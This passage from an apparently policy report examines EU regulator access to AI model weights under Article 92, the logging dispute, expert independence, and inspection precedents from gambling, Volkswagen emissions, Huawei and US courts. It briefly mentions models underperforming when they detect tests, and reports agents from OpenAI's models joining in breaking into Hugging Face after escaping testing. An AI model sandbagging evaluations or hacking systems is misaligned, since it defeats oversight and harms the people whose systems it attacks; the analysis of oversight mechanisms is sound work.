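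The industry bodies also doubt that the Commission has the legal power to go this far. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and both associations argued that the draft list went beyond Article 92. Uuk considered the list a clarification that would prevent long legal battles over what the Commission can demand. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and expressly includes source code, so it could plausibly cover weights too. Access to third-party servers is harder to justify, because Article 92 provides for access to "the model". Only the EU courts can settle these questions, and a developer that receives an access decision has good reason to bring a case.

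### Who carries out the inspection

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It may choose experts through a public call with selection criteria, directly from the scientific panel, or through a procedure under the EU's general financial rules. It can also use the public call to build a standing list, then appoint experts from that list without a further selection.

To judge independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, earlier evaluations the expert has done for it, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must also declare their interests, as Uuk had asked, and stay independent throughout the appointment. Uuk also wanted to bar them from joining a developer for 12 months afterwards, but the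 regulation does not. An expert could therefore join a rival laboratory soon after seeing how a model works, bound only by a continuing duty of secrecy.

Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, because most people who can do this work have recent ties to the industry. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for drug companies in the previous three years, but he also recommended a transitional period until August 2028 in which people could move straight from AI companies into evaluation. Christoph likewise describes both the pool of qualified evaluators and the AI Office unit that oversees the most capable models as small.

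CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave developers no formal way to object to an expert, although a developer may know of past lawsuits or links to competitors that the Commission has missed. The final text lets a developer submit "reasoned observations" on an appointed expert, but not veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria, but it doesn't have to. The regulation doesn't suspend the inspection while the Commission considers the observations.

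A developer may comment on an expert's expertise, independence and ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. These criteria don't include security, so a developer that doubts the security of an expert's laptop has no clear right to raise the issue. It would have to do so informally, or present poor security as a lack of diligence. Experts do have security duties of their own, and the Commission can remove an expert who fails to maintain adequate confidentiality measures.

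CCIA Europe also feared that one expert might examine the models of several competitors and pass secrets between them, even by accident. The Commission now has to consider an expert's earlier evaluations, but it can still appoint the same person again, and will probably have to because there are so few candidates.

### The dispute over logs

A log is an automatic record of what happens on a computer system. The March 2026 draft would have let the Commission make a developer "disable and remove any logging measures" that could track the Commission's access to a model. This clause created the greatest conflict in the draft between honest testing and security.

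Uuk welcomed the clause because a developer that can watch the Commission's tests can adapt its model to them. The developer can learn from a log of prompts which dangers the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors who suspect a company of concealing something also have good reason to keep it from seeing their prompts.

CCIA Europe replied that switching off logs would conflict with Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. It said this might also break rules that data protection, cybersecurity or financial regulators enforce. BSA found no basis for the clause in Article 92 and argued that without logs a developer can't verify that inspectors used their access only for the stated purpose. To keep tests confidential, BSA instead proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, and CCIA Europe proposed a controlled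 environment for evaluations.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different logs. Uuk's argument concerns logs of inspectors' prompts, the model's answers and the analyses inspectors run, while the industry's security argument concerns logs of who connected, which files they opened and how much data left the system. The text of a small test takes up a few megabytes, and a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take up about eight gigabytes, far less than a one-terabyte weight file. A counter on outgoing data could therefore distinguish test text from a copied weight file without revealing the inspectors' questions. Even RAND's lowest security level requires a log entry whenever someone accesses the weights, so a developer that had to switch off access logs would fall below that level during the inspection.

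In the final version, the Commission may require a developer to disable logs "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process", and the draft's words "and remove" are gone. This is an improvement, because the Commission can no longer order developers to remove logging measures altogether and needs a reason for each log it wants disabled. It will easily justify disabling records of prompts, but it would have a much weaker case for disabling a count of outgoing bytes.

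The new wording still doesn't resolve the main conflict. It covers any log that could track the Commission's access, including security logs, lets the Commission decide what is necessary, and doesn't mention Article 55. A developer that obeys an order has a good defence if the Commission later accuses it of poor security, but perhaps not if another regulator does. The clause also doesn't specify whether "the Commission's access" includes access by an independent expert working on the Commission's behalf, although it would make little sense to exclude it.

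The regulation also does not require anyone else to keep a record while the developer's logs are off. If the weights later appeared on a criminal forum, nobody could show whether they had leaked through the inspection. The Commission should worry about this as much as the developer does, because it could not clear its own people. An access decision should therefore name the logs the developer must disable, leave the others running, and put a third party or the Commission in charge of any record that the developer may not see.

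### What the objections changed

Apart from the logging clause, the April consultation changed procedure more than it changed the scope of access.

| Subject | What commenters asked for | The final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | BSA: no third-party access | Access remains possible |
| System state | BSA: inspect only | Inspect and modify |
| Employee-level access | BSA: delete it | Kept, as part of an open-ended list |
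| Model versions | Uuk: name versions with and without safety measures | Doesn't name them, though employee-level access would normally cover both |
| Structured dialogue | BSA: compulsory before an access decision | Optional |
| Objections to experts | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Written comments, no veto |
| Reply to preliminary findings | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks instead of 14 days | At least 21 days |

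BSA also worried that less trustworthy governments would copy a European demand for weights. It gives no example of a government that has done so, and a government willing to coerce a developer doesn't need a European precedent. The precedent could still make refusal harder, because a developer that has given the Commission a copy can no longer say that it never gives weights to governments, and has to explain why it would treat another government differently.

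The strength of the precedent will therefore depend on how the Commission uses the power. If inspectors run their analyses in the developer's data centre, the precedent does little harm, because a hostile state that followed it would not get a copy of the weights. BSA noted that the EU's Code of Practice already lets developers offer outside evaluators API access, testing on the developer's premises, or secure hardware. The code governs evaluations that developers arrange themselves and doesn't limit the Commission, but it shows that European practice has alternatives to handing over weights.

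### A separate rule for source code

The Act has a different rule for the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. This rule covers the finished product, whatever model is inside it, and national authorities usually enforce it. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's current edition, an authority gets the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient.

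This is the last-resort test that CCIA Europe wanted for models. Legislators wrote it into Article 74 and could apparently have done the same in Article 92, which weakens the argument that Article 92 implies such a test for every kind of access. Trade policy may explain part of the difference. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, they show that the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft Act, and that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict authorities' access to source code. Governments can thus limit each other's demands by treaty, which is relevant to BSA's worry about copycats, though the documents concern source code and not weights.

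In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the source-code provisions to be removed. The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left Article 74 unchanged. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. An authority may ask for the code only to check those requirements, so it will have little reason to use the power before they apply.

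The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a second way to investigate AI companies, which has attracted less attention than the dispute over weights. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also trained the underlying model, which would include a company's own chatbot. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officials supervising these systems may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies and seal rooms. National police can help them if the company resists. The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection, a power that Uuk found missing from the rules on models.

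Read literally, the power to copy "data" on any medium covers a weight file. The inspection would have to serve the Office's supervision of the system, and a court might well refuse to let the Office use it in place of a model evaluation under Article 92. The power also applies only to premises in the EU, so it does not cover weights on American servers. But a developer that keeps copies in a European data centre should plan for officials to arrive in person. The inspection rules have no equivalent of the access decision's written technical conditions.

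### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission started by requesting information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer who represents developers and he quotes the title of the document.

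The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies had to supply summaries of their training data, which they had not published, and explain how they comply with copyright law. The document's title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient because companies need not answer a simple request under the Omnibus rules for AI systems. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

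The Commission soon had questions about security incidents as well. During tests in July, OpenAI's models had produced more than 700 agents that joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had reported similar cases. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. On 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions about how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026).

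No access decision under Article 92 had been made public by early December 2026, but the Commission may have made one, since neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish them. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, described the requests in October as an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were a possible next step. The Commission's questions so far don't require access to weights, and a developer's incident reports and records of what its agents did would answer them better.

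Any access decision about these incidents would also face the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject that view, the Commission couldn't demand access to a model until its developer released it, and the most useful time to inspect it may have passed by then.

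The Commission is preparing to do more testing itself. *EU-Kommission* (2026), an etailment article citing the German outlet Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission hasn't said whether weights would enter these environments or whether the environments would only connect to the developers' systems.

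Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, which gave it access sooner than the EU. According to The Decoder's article *The EU wants to regulate AI*, in May 2026 the institute was the only public body that had directly tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting to test it. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

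Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer is willing and free to give it. In September 2026 the White House asked AI laboratories to delay giving the British institute access to their models. British law does not require laboratories to submit to testing, so a laboratory can agree to such a request without breaking it. If the Commission had already adopted a decision requiring access, the same laboratory would have to refuse the White House or risk a fine of 3% of its turnover, because Articles 92 and 101 make no exception for requests from other governments.

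## How other regulators have inspected proprietary software

The European Commission has published no access decision, so there is no public record yet of what happens when it compels a developer to give it access to a model. Other regulators have inspected companies' secret software for decades. Their methods of checking software apply fairly well to model weights, but most of their storage methods do not.

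### Gambling machines: code in the laboratory

A slot machine is a computer whose program decides how often the player wins, so gambling regulators want someone to read the program before a casino installs the machine. Programmers write the program as source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file the machine runs.

In New Jersey, a state laboratory reads the source code of gaming devices. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Information Required for New Gaming Device Approval* (2005) asked manufacturers for all their source code, the binaries, and a compiler or access to one, so that the state could build the program itself. The Division still asks for source code, along with emulators (software that imitates the machine) and test results showing that nobody can predict the random numbers. One of its units keeps all the documents from testing.

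Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Submission requirements*, a product doesn't count as submitted until the state has everything it needs to test it, so a manufacturer that withholds code can't get its machine approved. The European Commission has less leverage over AI developers because they can release a model without its approval, and it has to rely mainly on fines.

Nevada relies mostly on private laboratories to inspect the software in gaming machines. A manufacturer normally needs a laboratory's certificate before it applies to the state. It then gives the state technical descriptions, the payout mathematics and the laboratory's report number. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) doesn't list source code among the items to submit for a new machine, although it has a catch-all for anything else the state needs.

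One such testing company is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), which also writes technical standards, including GLI-11 for gaming devices. Many regulators use these standards as a starting point for their own rules, according to its *GLI Standards* page. GLI analyzes a random number generator by reading the source code, running statistical tests on the output and verifying the software, according to its *Composite Submission Requirements* (2016). It also asks for complete source code, the binaries and instructions for changing the generator's values in the machine's memory, according to *Submit New Software*. This is deep access, comparable to letting an inspector read and alter an AI model's activations.

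The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) sets strict rules for the people who get this access. A laboratory and its staff may hold no financial interest in any manufacturer. Only the laboratory's own employees may do the testing, unless the state agrees otherwise, and it must check their backgrounds for theft, gambling offences and links to organised crime. For their first year, employees who join from a manufacturer may not test products they worked on there. State officials can enter the laboratory at any time. The Commission's rules for independent experts are looser on most of these points. However, manufacturers in Nevada pay the laboratories directly, which gives the laboratories an incentive to please them.

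The rules on the code itself are much weaker. A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and "security and access control systems designed to secure" what manufacturers entrust to it. Regulation 14 doesn't specify how strong these systems must be or what kind of attacker they should stop. The laboratory must also keep all submission and testing documents, even after it closes, unless it hands them to the state. Applied to AI, these rules could leave weight files in private laboratories indefinitely, with no fixed standard of protection.

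### Ronald Dale Harris

A regulator's own employee committed the best-known misuse of access to gambling software. Ronald Dale Harris worked in the electronics division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s. His colleagues used laptops to check that slot machines in casinos worked correctly, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code that paid a jackpot whenever someone bet a particular sequence of coins, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*.

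By late 1994, Harris no longer needed to tamper with anything, because he had a program that predicted results in video poker and keno, a game like a lottery. The "random" numbers in an electronic game usually come from a formula, so anyone who knows the formula can predict them. Suppose a machine multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. A player who knows the formula and sees the 6 can work out every number that follows. Real generators are far more complicated, but they can be predicted for the same reason.

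In December 1994, Harris and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a keno machine in Las Vegas in less than five minutes. They then tried a casino in Atlantic City, where McNeal won $100,000 and police arrested him before the casino paid. The win relied on "highly confidential" source code, according to an Associated Press account quoted in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* reports that Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating and became the first former Nevada regulator on the state's list of people barred from casinos. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

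Each of his two methods has an AI equivalent. An inspector's laptop that connects to a developer's servers could introduce malicious code, whether or not the inspector knows. An inspector with permission to modify a model could also plant a backdoor in it, which is another reason to give inspectors a separate running copy and discard it afterwards. The second method needed only knowledge, and an AI inspector could similarly leave knowing a training technique.

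Harris's access was legitimate, so checks on outsiders would not have stopped him. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who ran the board's Las Vegas laboratory, with uncovering the slot cheating. This suggests that review by colleagues can work, though slowly. The state traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, but the prosecutor said nobody knew the true total. Harris was easier to catch than a weight thief would be, because he had to collect his winnings in public, while someone who copies weights can use them in private and may never be caught.

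### Checking which program is running

Gambling regulators use hashes to check that the program a casino installs is the one they approved. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. With a good function, nobody can practically alter a file without changing its hash, or reconstruct a file as complex as a model from the hash.

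In Nevada, the laboratory that tests a gambling machine must confirm that the source code it reviewed produces software materially identical to the software it tested. Its report lists the hash of every relevant file as it will appear once installed. An inspector in a casino can hash the files on a machine and, if the hashes match those in the report, conclude that the machine holds the program the laboratory examined.

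How well a hash check detects tampering depends on the kind of hash. NIGC's *System Verification* (2017), a training course for regulators of tribal casinos, lists methods ranging from modern hashes to CRC-16, a simple error check with only 65,536 possible results. CRC-16 will usually catch accidental damage, but a cheat can adjust a few unused bytes until an altered program gives the same result as the original. Nevada specifies SHA-1, an older hash function, or another method that the board's chair approves. In 2017, researchers built two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. This weakness matters most when the cheat makes both files, rather than having to match a file that someone else made. A dishonest AI developer could in principle prepare two weight files with the same SHA-1 hash, show one to the regulator and serve the other, so an inspection should use SHA-256 or something stronger.

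The hash also has to be computed honestly. *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*, in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, requires slot machines to produce, within 20 minutes, a hash that depends on a key as well as the program. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the machine can't repeat an answer it stored earlier. But it could hash an untouched copy of the approved program while running a different program. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires gaming devices to calculate their own hashes when a monitoring system asks, so the check relies on the device to report them accurately.

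Hashing is even more useful for weights than for slot machines, because it can prove that two files match without anyone handing over either file. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and the hash fits on one line of a report. A regulator could hash the weights it tests on the developer's premises, then return months later to check that customers are still getting the same model.

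Developers often convert a trained model before serving it, for example by rounding each weight to fewer bits or splitting the file across several chips. This changes the hash even when nobody has cheated, so the inspector needs to watch or repeat the conversion, then record the hash of the version customers use. A matching file on disk also doesn't prove that the chips have loaded it. To confirm that, the inspector has to watch it load or rely on hardware that can prove what it is running.

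Nevada's rebuild has no affordable equivalent for frontier models. A compiler can recreate a slot machine's program from its source code in minutes, but recreating a model from its training records would mean paying for the training again, and the result would probably still differ slightly. Regulators can therefore use a hash to check which weights a developer uses, but not what it trained them on.

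Even a good hash reveals altered software only if someone checks it. In a Nevada bingo case, officials believed someone had altered the software after it left the manufacturer, letting a player use more cards than he had paid for. They learned of it through a tip about odd play, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Software flaw could have allowed man to cheat*.

### What a copied program is worth

Gambling laboratories receive binaries as well as source code. A binary can run as soon as someone copies it, as model weights can, while source code must first be understood and compiled. This difference makes weights riskier to share than source code, but not riskier than binaries.

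KNPR's *Adventures in slot machine hacking* (2011) describes how Rodolfo Rodriquez Cabrera built an illegal business across several countries by cloning slot machines made by International Game Technology. The company had designed its circuit boards to reject any memory card that lacked a security chip with a supposedly uncrackable code. This protection was an obstacle to copying, but Cabrera's business shows that it can fail.

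Model weights usually lack this protection because the file can be used without a chip from the developer. A cloned slot machine costs its maker a sale and may cheat some players, while a copied AI model might help its new owner break into computer networks. A gambling regulator can therefore reasonably accept a risk of leaks that would be too high for a frontier model.

### Vehicle emissions: road tests before code

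Car regulators long relied on something close to black-box access. They put a car on rollers, had it follow a published pattern of speeds, and measured the exhaust. Volkswagen exploited this with a defeat device, software that reduced pollution during the test and allowed much more on the road.

US rules already required manufacturers to disclose their auxiliary emission control devices, which include any software that changes how the pollution controls behave under certain conditions. Volkswagen did not disclose its defeat device. The regulator relied on the company to describe its software honestly, and the company had a strong reason to hide the device.

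Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating without testers needing to read the cars' code. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), fitted portable equipment to diesel cars and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused it of cheating.

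In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues explained how the device worked in *How They Did It*, by analysing the firmware (the built-in software) of an engine computer made by Bosch. The firmware treated the car as under test until it could rule a test out. It tracked the distance covered and the time since the car had passed a certain speed, and compared these with curves drawn around official tests, such as an American one that lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. Once the car had strayed outside every curve, the software switched to the dirtier mode. In its documentation, Bosch called this logic the "acoustic condition".

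The researchers then wrote a program to look for such curves. They ran it on 963 firmware images, and it finished on 924 of them (the paper's introduction says 926). It flagged a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%. At least one curve was active in 333 of those. In the other 73, the settings made every check fail, so the device was switched off. An analysis took under two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

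The code also showed how the device had changed over the years. Volkswagen firmware from December 2014 checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers. By then, Californian regulators were already investigating. A road test could not have shown when the company added this check.

Contag and colleagues got firmware from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who tune their own cars, who also traded Bosch's internal documents. None of this material came from a regulator. The page numbers on one of the documents run to 8,771, so even a regulator that had received it could easily have missed the relevant pages. The material had leaked through ordinary business long before any inspection, and in this case the leak helped to explain the fraud.

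Their tool searched for the kind of curve Volkswagen used, so it would miss many other defeat devices. The Fiat 500X, for example, used a simple timer, which the researchers found by hand. Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, later examined the software of dozens of engine computers, and *10 years of Dieselgate*, by Domke and Burger, describes how difficult such findings are to document. Because of this difficulty, testing remains useful, and ICCT's *VW defeat devices* proposes a seven-step method for spotting suspicious behaviour from vehicle tests alone.

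An AI model that recognises a test and underperforms is much like a car that recognises an emissions test and changes its behaviour, and a regulator can investigate it in the same order. It can first compare the model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, for instance by opening an anonymous customer account. It needs access to the model's internals only if the two differ or if it has other grounds for suspicion. It will probably learn less from that access than Contag and colleagues learned from car firmware. They could read a labelled variable and plot a curve against an official test, but weights have no labels, and in AuditBench the tools for reading a model's internals often failed to help.

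The EU has since required carmakers to document their emission strategies in more detail. Its rules have allowed the manufacturer to keep the confidential part of this documentation if the approval authority agrees. The authority reviews that part, marks and dates it, and can ask to see it again while the approval lasts. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a regulator could treat model weights the same way, leaving them with the developer and keeping only their hash. The regulator could use the hash to detect whether the developer later produced a different file, but not to recover a deleted one.

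### Medical devices: documents first, code by invitation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the software in medical devices mainly from documents. Under its 2023 guidance, the agency asks for a description of the software, a risk analysis, the software's requirements and architecture, test results and a list of known bugs. It asks for more design detail where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, but it doesn't routinely ask for source code.

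The agency went further with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps, some of which it linked to software. In 2010, it invited manufacturers to send in their pump code before applying for approval, so that its experts could run static analysis, an automated search for errors that doesn't run the program. The offer was voluntary, but it gave manufacturers a chance to find mistakes before the formal review. It is unclear how many accepted or what the analysis found.

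With de facto white-box access to an AI model, the regulator sends its analysis tool to the developer, the reverse of the FDA's arrangement. The tool is usually far smaller and less sensitive than the model it examines.

US law makes it a crime for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work, with exceptions for purposes such as court proceedings. FDA rules also exclude trade secrets from the records the public can request. Both deal with confidentiality, not security.

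### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain faced a harder problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British networks used Huawei's equipment, and the government feared that the Chinese state might exploit that equipment for spying or sabotage. In 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury where engineers could examine its source code. Huawei employed the engineers, and the British government gave them security clearance. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official reported on their work each year.

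In 2019, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risk to national security, the issue that had led to the centre's creation. The engineers had trouble showing that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce matching binaries. They also found poor engineering, including 70 full copies of four versions of the same security library in one product. British officials blamed the defects on bad practice, not on the Chinese state.

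In 2020, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks and ordered them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which made Huawei's future supply of chips uncertain, so a decade of inspection had little to do with the decision. No leak of Huawei's code from the centre is publicly known.

The staffing is the most useful part of this precedent for AI. A developer could employ the specialists who work on its weights and keep them on its own premises, while the state grants their security clearances and supervises their work. The developer wouldn't have to trust a foreign laboratory, although a regulator that suspects the developer of lying may also want its own people present. Matching the inspected product to the deployed one should also be easier, because weights aren't compiled.

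### Source-code reviews in Russia

In the Russian cases, the companies distrusted the inspectors. In June 2017, Reuters reported that Western technology companies, including Cisco, IBM and SAP, had let Russian authorities or their approved contractors review the source code of products such as firewalls so that the companies could sell them in Russia. The stated purpose was to find backdoors, but American officials feared that the reviewers would also find ordinary flaws that Russian intelligence could use in attacks.

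Companies usually held the Russian reviews in clean rooms, secure sites where reviewers could read the code but not copy or change it. Symantec stopped taking part because it doubted that the laboratory reviewing its code was independent enough of the Russian state. In October 2017, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a review of ArcSight, a product the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. The company said the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the site. Reuters reported no attack that it could trace to the reviews.

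A clean room protects weights better than it protects source code, because a reviewer can memorise a flaw in a firewall's code but not a weight file. The precedent also shows that it matters who appoints the reviewer, since a company that needs a certificate to enter a market may accept a laboratory it would otherwise refuse.

In 2018, Congress required technology suppliers to tell the Pentagon when they had let certain foreign governments review their code. If AI developers had a similar duty, a government would at least learn which other states had examined the weights of models it uses.

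### What trade agreements allow

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts can still require a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

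The exception covers a targeted request like the Commission's but not a blanket demand at the border like Russia's. A gambling regulator's demand is harder to fit within the exception, because the regulator wants code from every manufacturer before any suspicion arises. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, instead limits its source-code rule to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

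It is doubtful that these clauses cover weights. Programmers write source code, while training produces weights, and a table of a trillion numbers is hard to describe as an algorithm "expressed in" the code that created it. If the clauses don't apply, a government could demand weights from every foreign developer without violating them, but it couldn't demand the much less dangerous program that loads the weights. If the clauses do apply, regulators and courts can still use the exception.

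Governments also disagree about how far to extend such clauses. In 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home. The North American agreement doesn't specify what its safeguards must include, so a promise of secrecy might be enough.

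## When a court will order a model to be inspected

The exceptions in those trade agreements let courts order disclosure in a particular case, and US courts often make a company show its source code to an opponent. Usually one side in a lawsuit asks the other for evidence, and a judge decides if they can't agree. So whether a model gets inspected depends largely on what the lawsuit is about.

### From request to order

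In a US federal civil case, a party that wants to inspect a model starts with a written request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers requests to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information, which plausibly includes model weights. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects and negotiation fails, the requesting party can file a motion to compel, and a judge decides whether the request falls within the scope of discovery under Rule 26.

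Under Rule 26, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, although it doesn't have to prove anything by itself, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

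If a novelist claims that a chatbot has memorised her book, the model's weights are relevant. A request for a copy of them could still be disproportionate, because outputs and token probabilities can usually show whether the model memorised the book. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 doesn't mention security, so the developer would have to argue that the risk of theft is part of the burden of producing the weights.

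Courts differ on which side has to persuade the judge. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas put the burden on the party resisting the request. Authors suing Meta wanted the datasets it had used to fine-tune its Llama models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California expected them to show that the request was worthwhile under the Rule 26 factors. They didn't have to prove that the datasets contained their books, since they couldn't know that without seeing the data.

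Rule 34 covers anything in a party's "possession, custody, or control", so a developer can't avoid a request by storing its weights with a cloud company. In May 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas used this rule to make X and xAI produce relevant messages from Elon Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, because he controlled those accounts. A business that only uses a model through an interface doesn't control the weights, so its opponent would have to subpoena the developer.

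A party usually can't withhold evidence just because it is a trade secret. But Rule 26 allows a judge to order that a trade secret be revealed only in a specified way, normally through a protective order that limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

A magistrate judge, who handles much of the work before trial, usually rules first. The district judge in charge of the case can overturn that ruling only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. District Judge Sidney Stein did so in the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, throwing out a finding that OpenAI had waived its right to keep legal advice confidential, as eDiscovery Today's *Order is “Clearly Erroneous”* (2026) describes. But a developer that wants to keep its weights on its own machines should make its full case to the magistrate judge, because it may not get a fresh hearing.

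### Who asks, and what they need

Copyright owners usually want to know what a developer trained its model on and whether the model can reproduce their work. They can often establish the second without inspecting the model. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. The court relied on a comparison of the lyrics with the models' responses to simple prompts.

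Injured users and their families need to know why a model behaved as it did in particular conversations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective. The most useful evidence in such a case is likely to be the conversations, the developer's safety tests, and the version of the model that the person used, which the developer may have since withdrawn.

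Criminal defendants have the strongest claim to see a model's internals, because software may have produced the evidence against them and they could go to prison. Antitrust plaintiffs have the weakest claim, because they mostly argue about contracts, prices and whether rival products could have worked together.

### Code access for a criminal defendant

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, is one of the most detailed rulings on such a request. In 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Some DNA samples were too small or too mixed for conventional analysis, so prosecutors used Cybergenetics' TrueAllele program, which calculates how strongly a sample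 points to one person rather than an unrelated stranger. The program linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

In the Superior Court of New Jersey case *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (2020), the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code so that it could challenge the program at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for trial. The trial judge refused. He found that studies had already validated TrueAllele and noted that prosecutors were willing to let the defence expert view the code at their office and take notes.

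The appeal court reversed the decision. It accepted that the code was a trade secret, but wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer". Nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method, and the court didn't consider the validation studies truly independent. A breath test can be checked against a blood sample, but there is no true value to check TrueAllele's result against, so the court considered examining the code the closest substitute.

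Under the ruling, a defendant must show a particularised need for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how an order could protect the company's intellectual property; and anything else unusual about the case. Pickett met this test with a detailed statement from a software engineer who had reviewed similar programs.

The two sides had agreed on the need for a protective order but not on its terms. Cybergenetics initially wanted to supervise and film the expert, allow only handwritten notes, and impose an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. It later dropped some conditions but kept the penalty and the limits on notes. The defence proposed that the expert work on a stand-alone computer supplied by the company, run whatever software the review required, and save excerpts for the report. Its proposal excluded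 anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product.

Cybergenetics' co-founder, Mark Perlin, had argued that inspecting the code was unnecessary and that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court instead took his estimate as a sign that an expert who could only look at the code would learn very little. It also found no precedent for the automatic penalty and pointed out that judges can already punish people who break their orders. It left the final terms to the trial judge.

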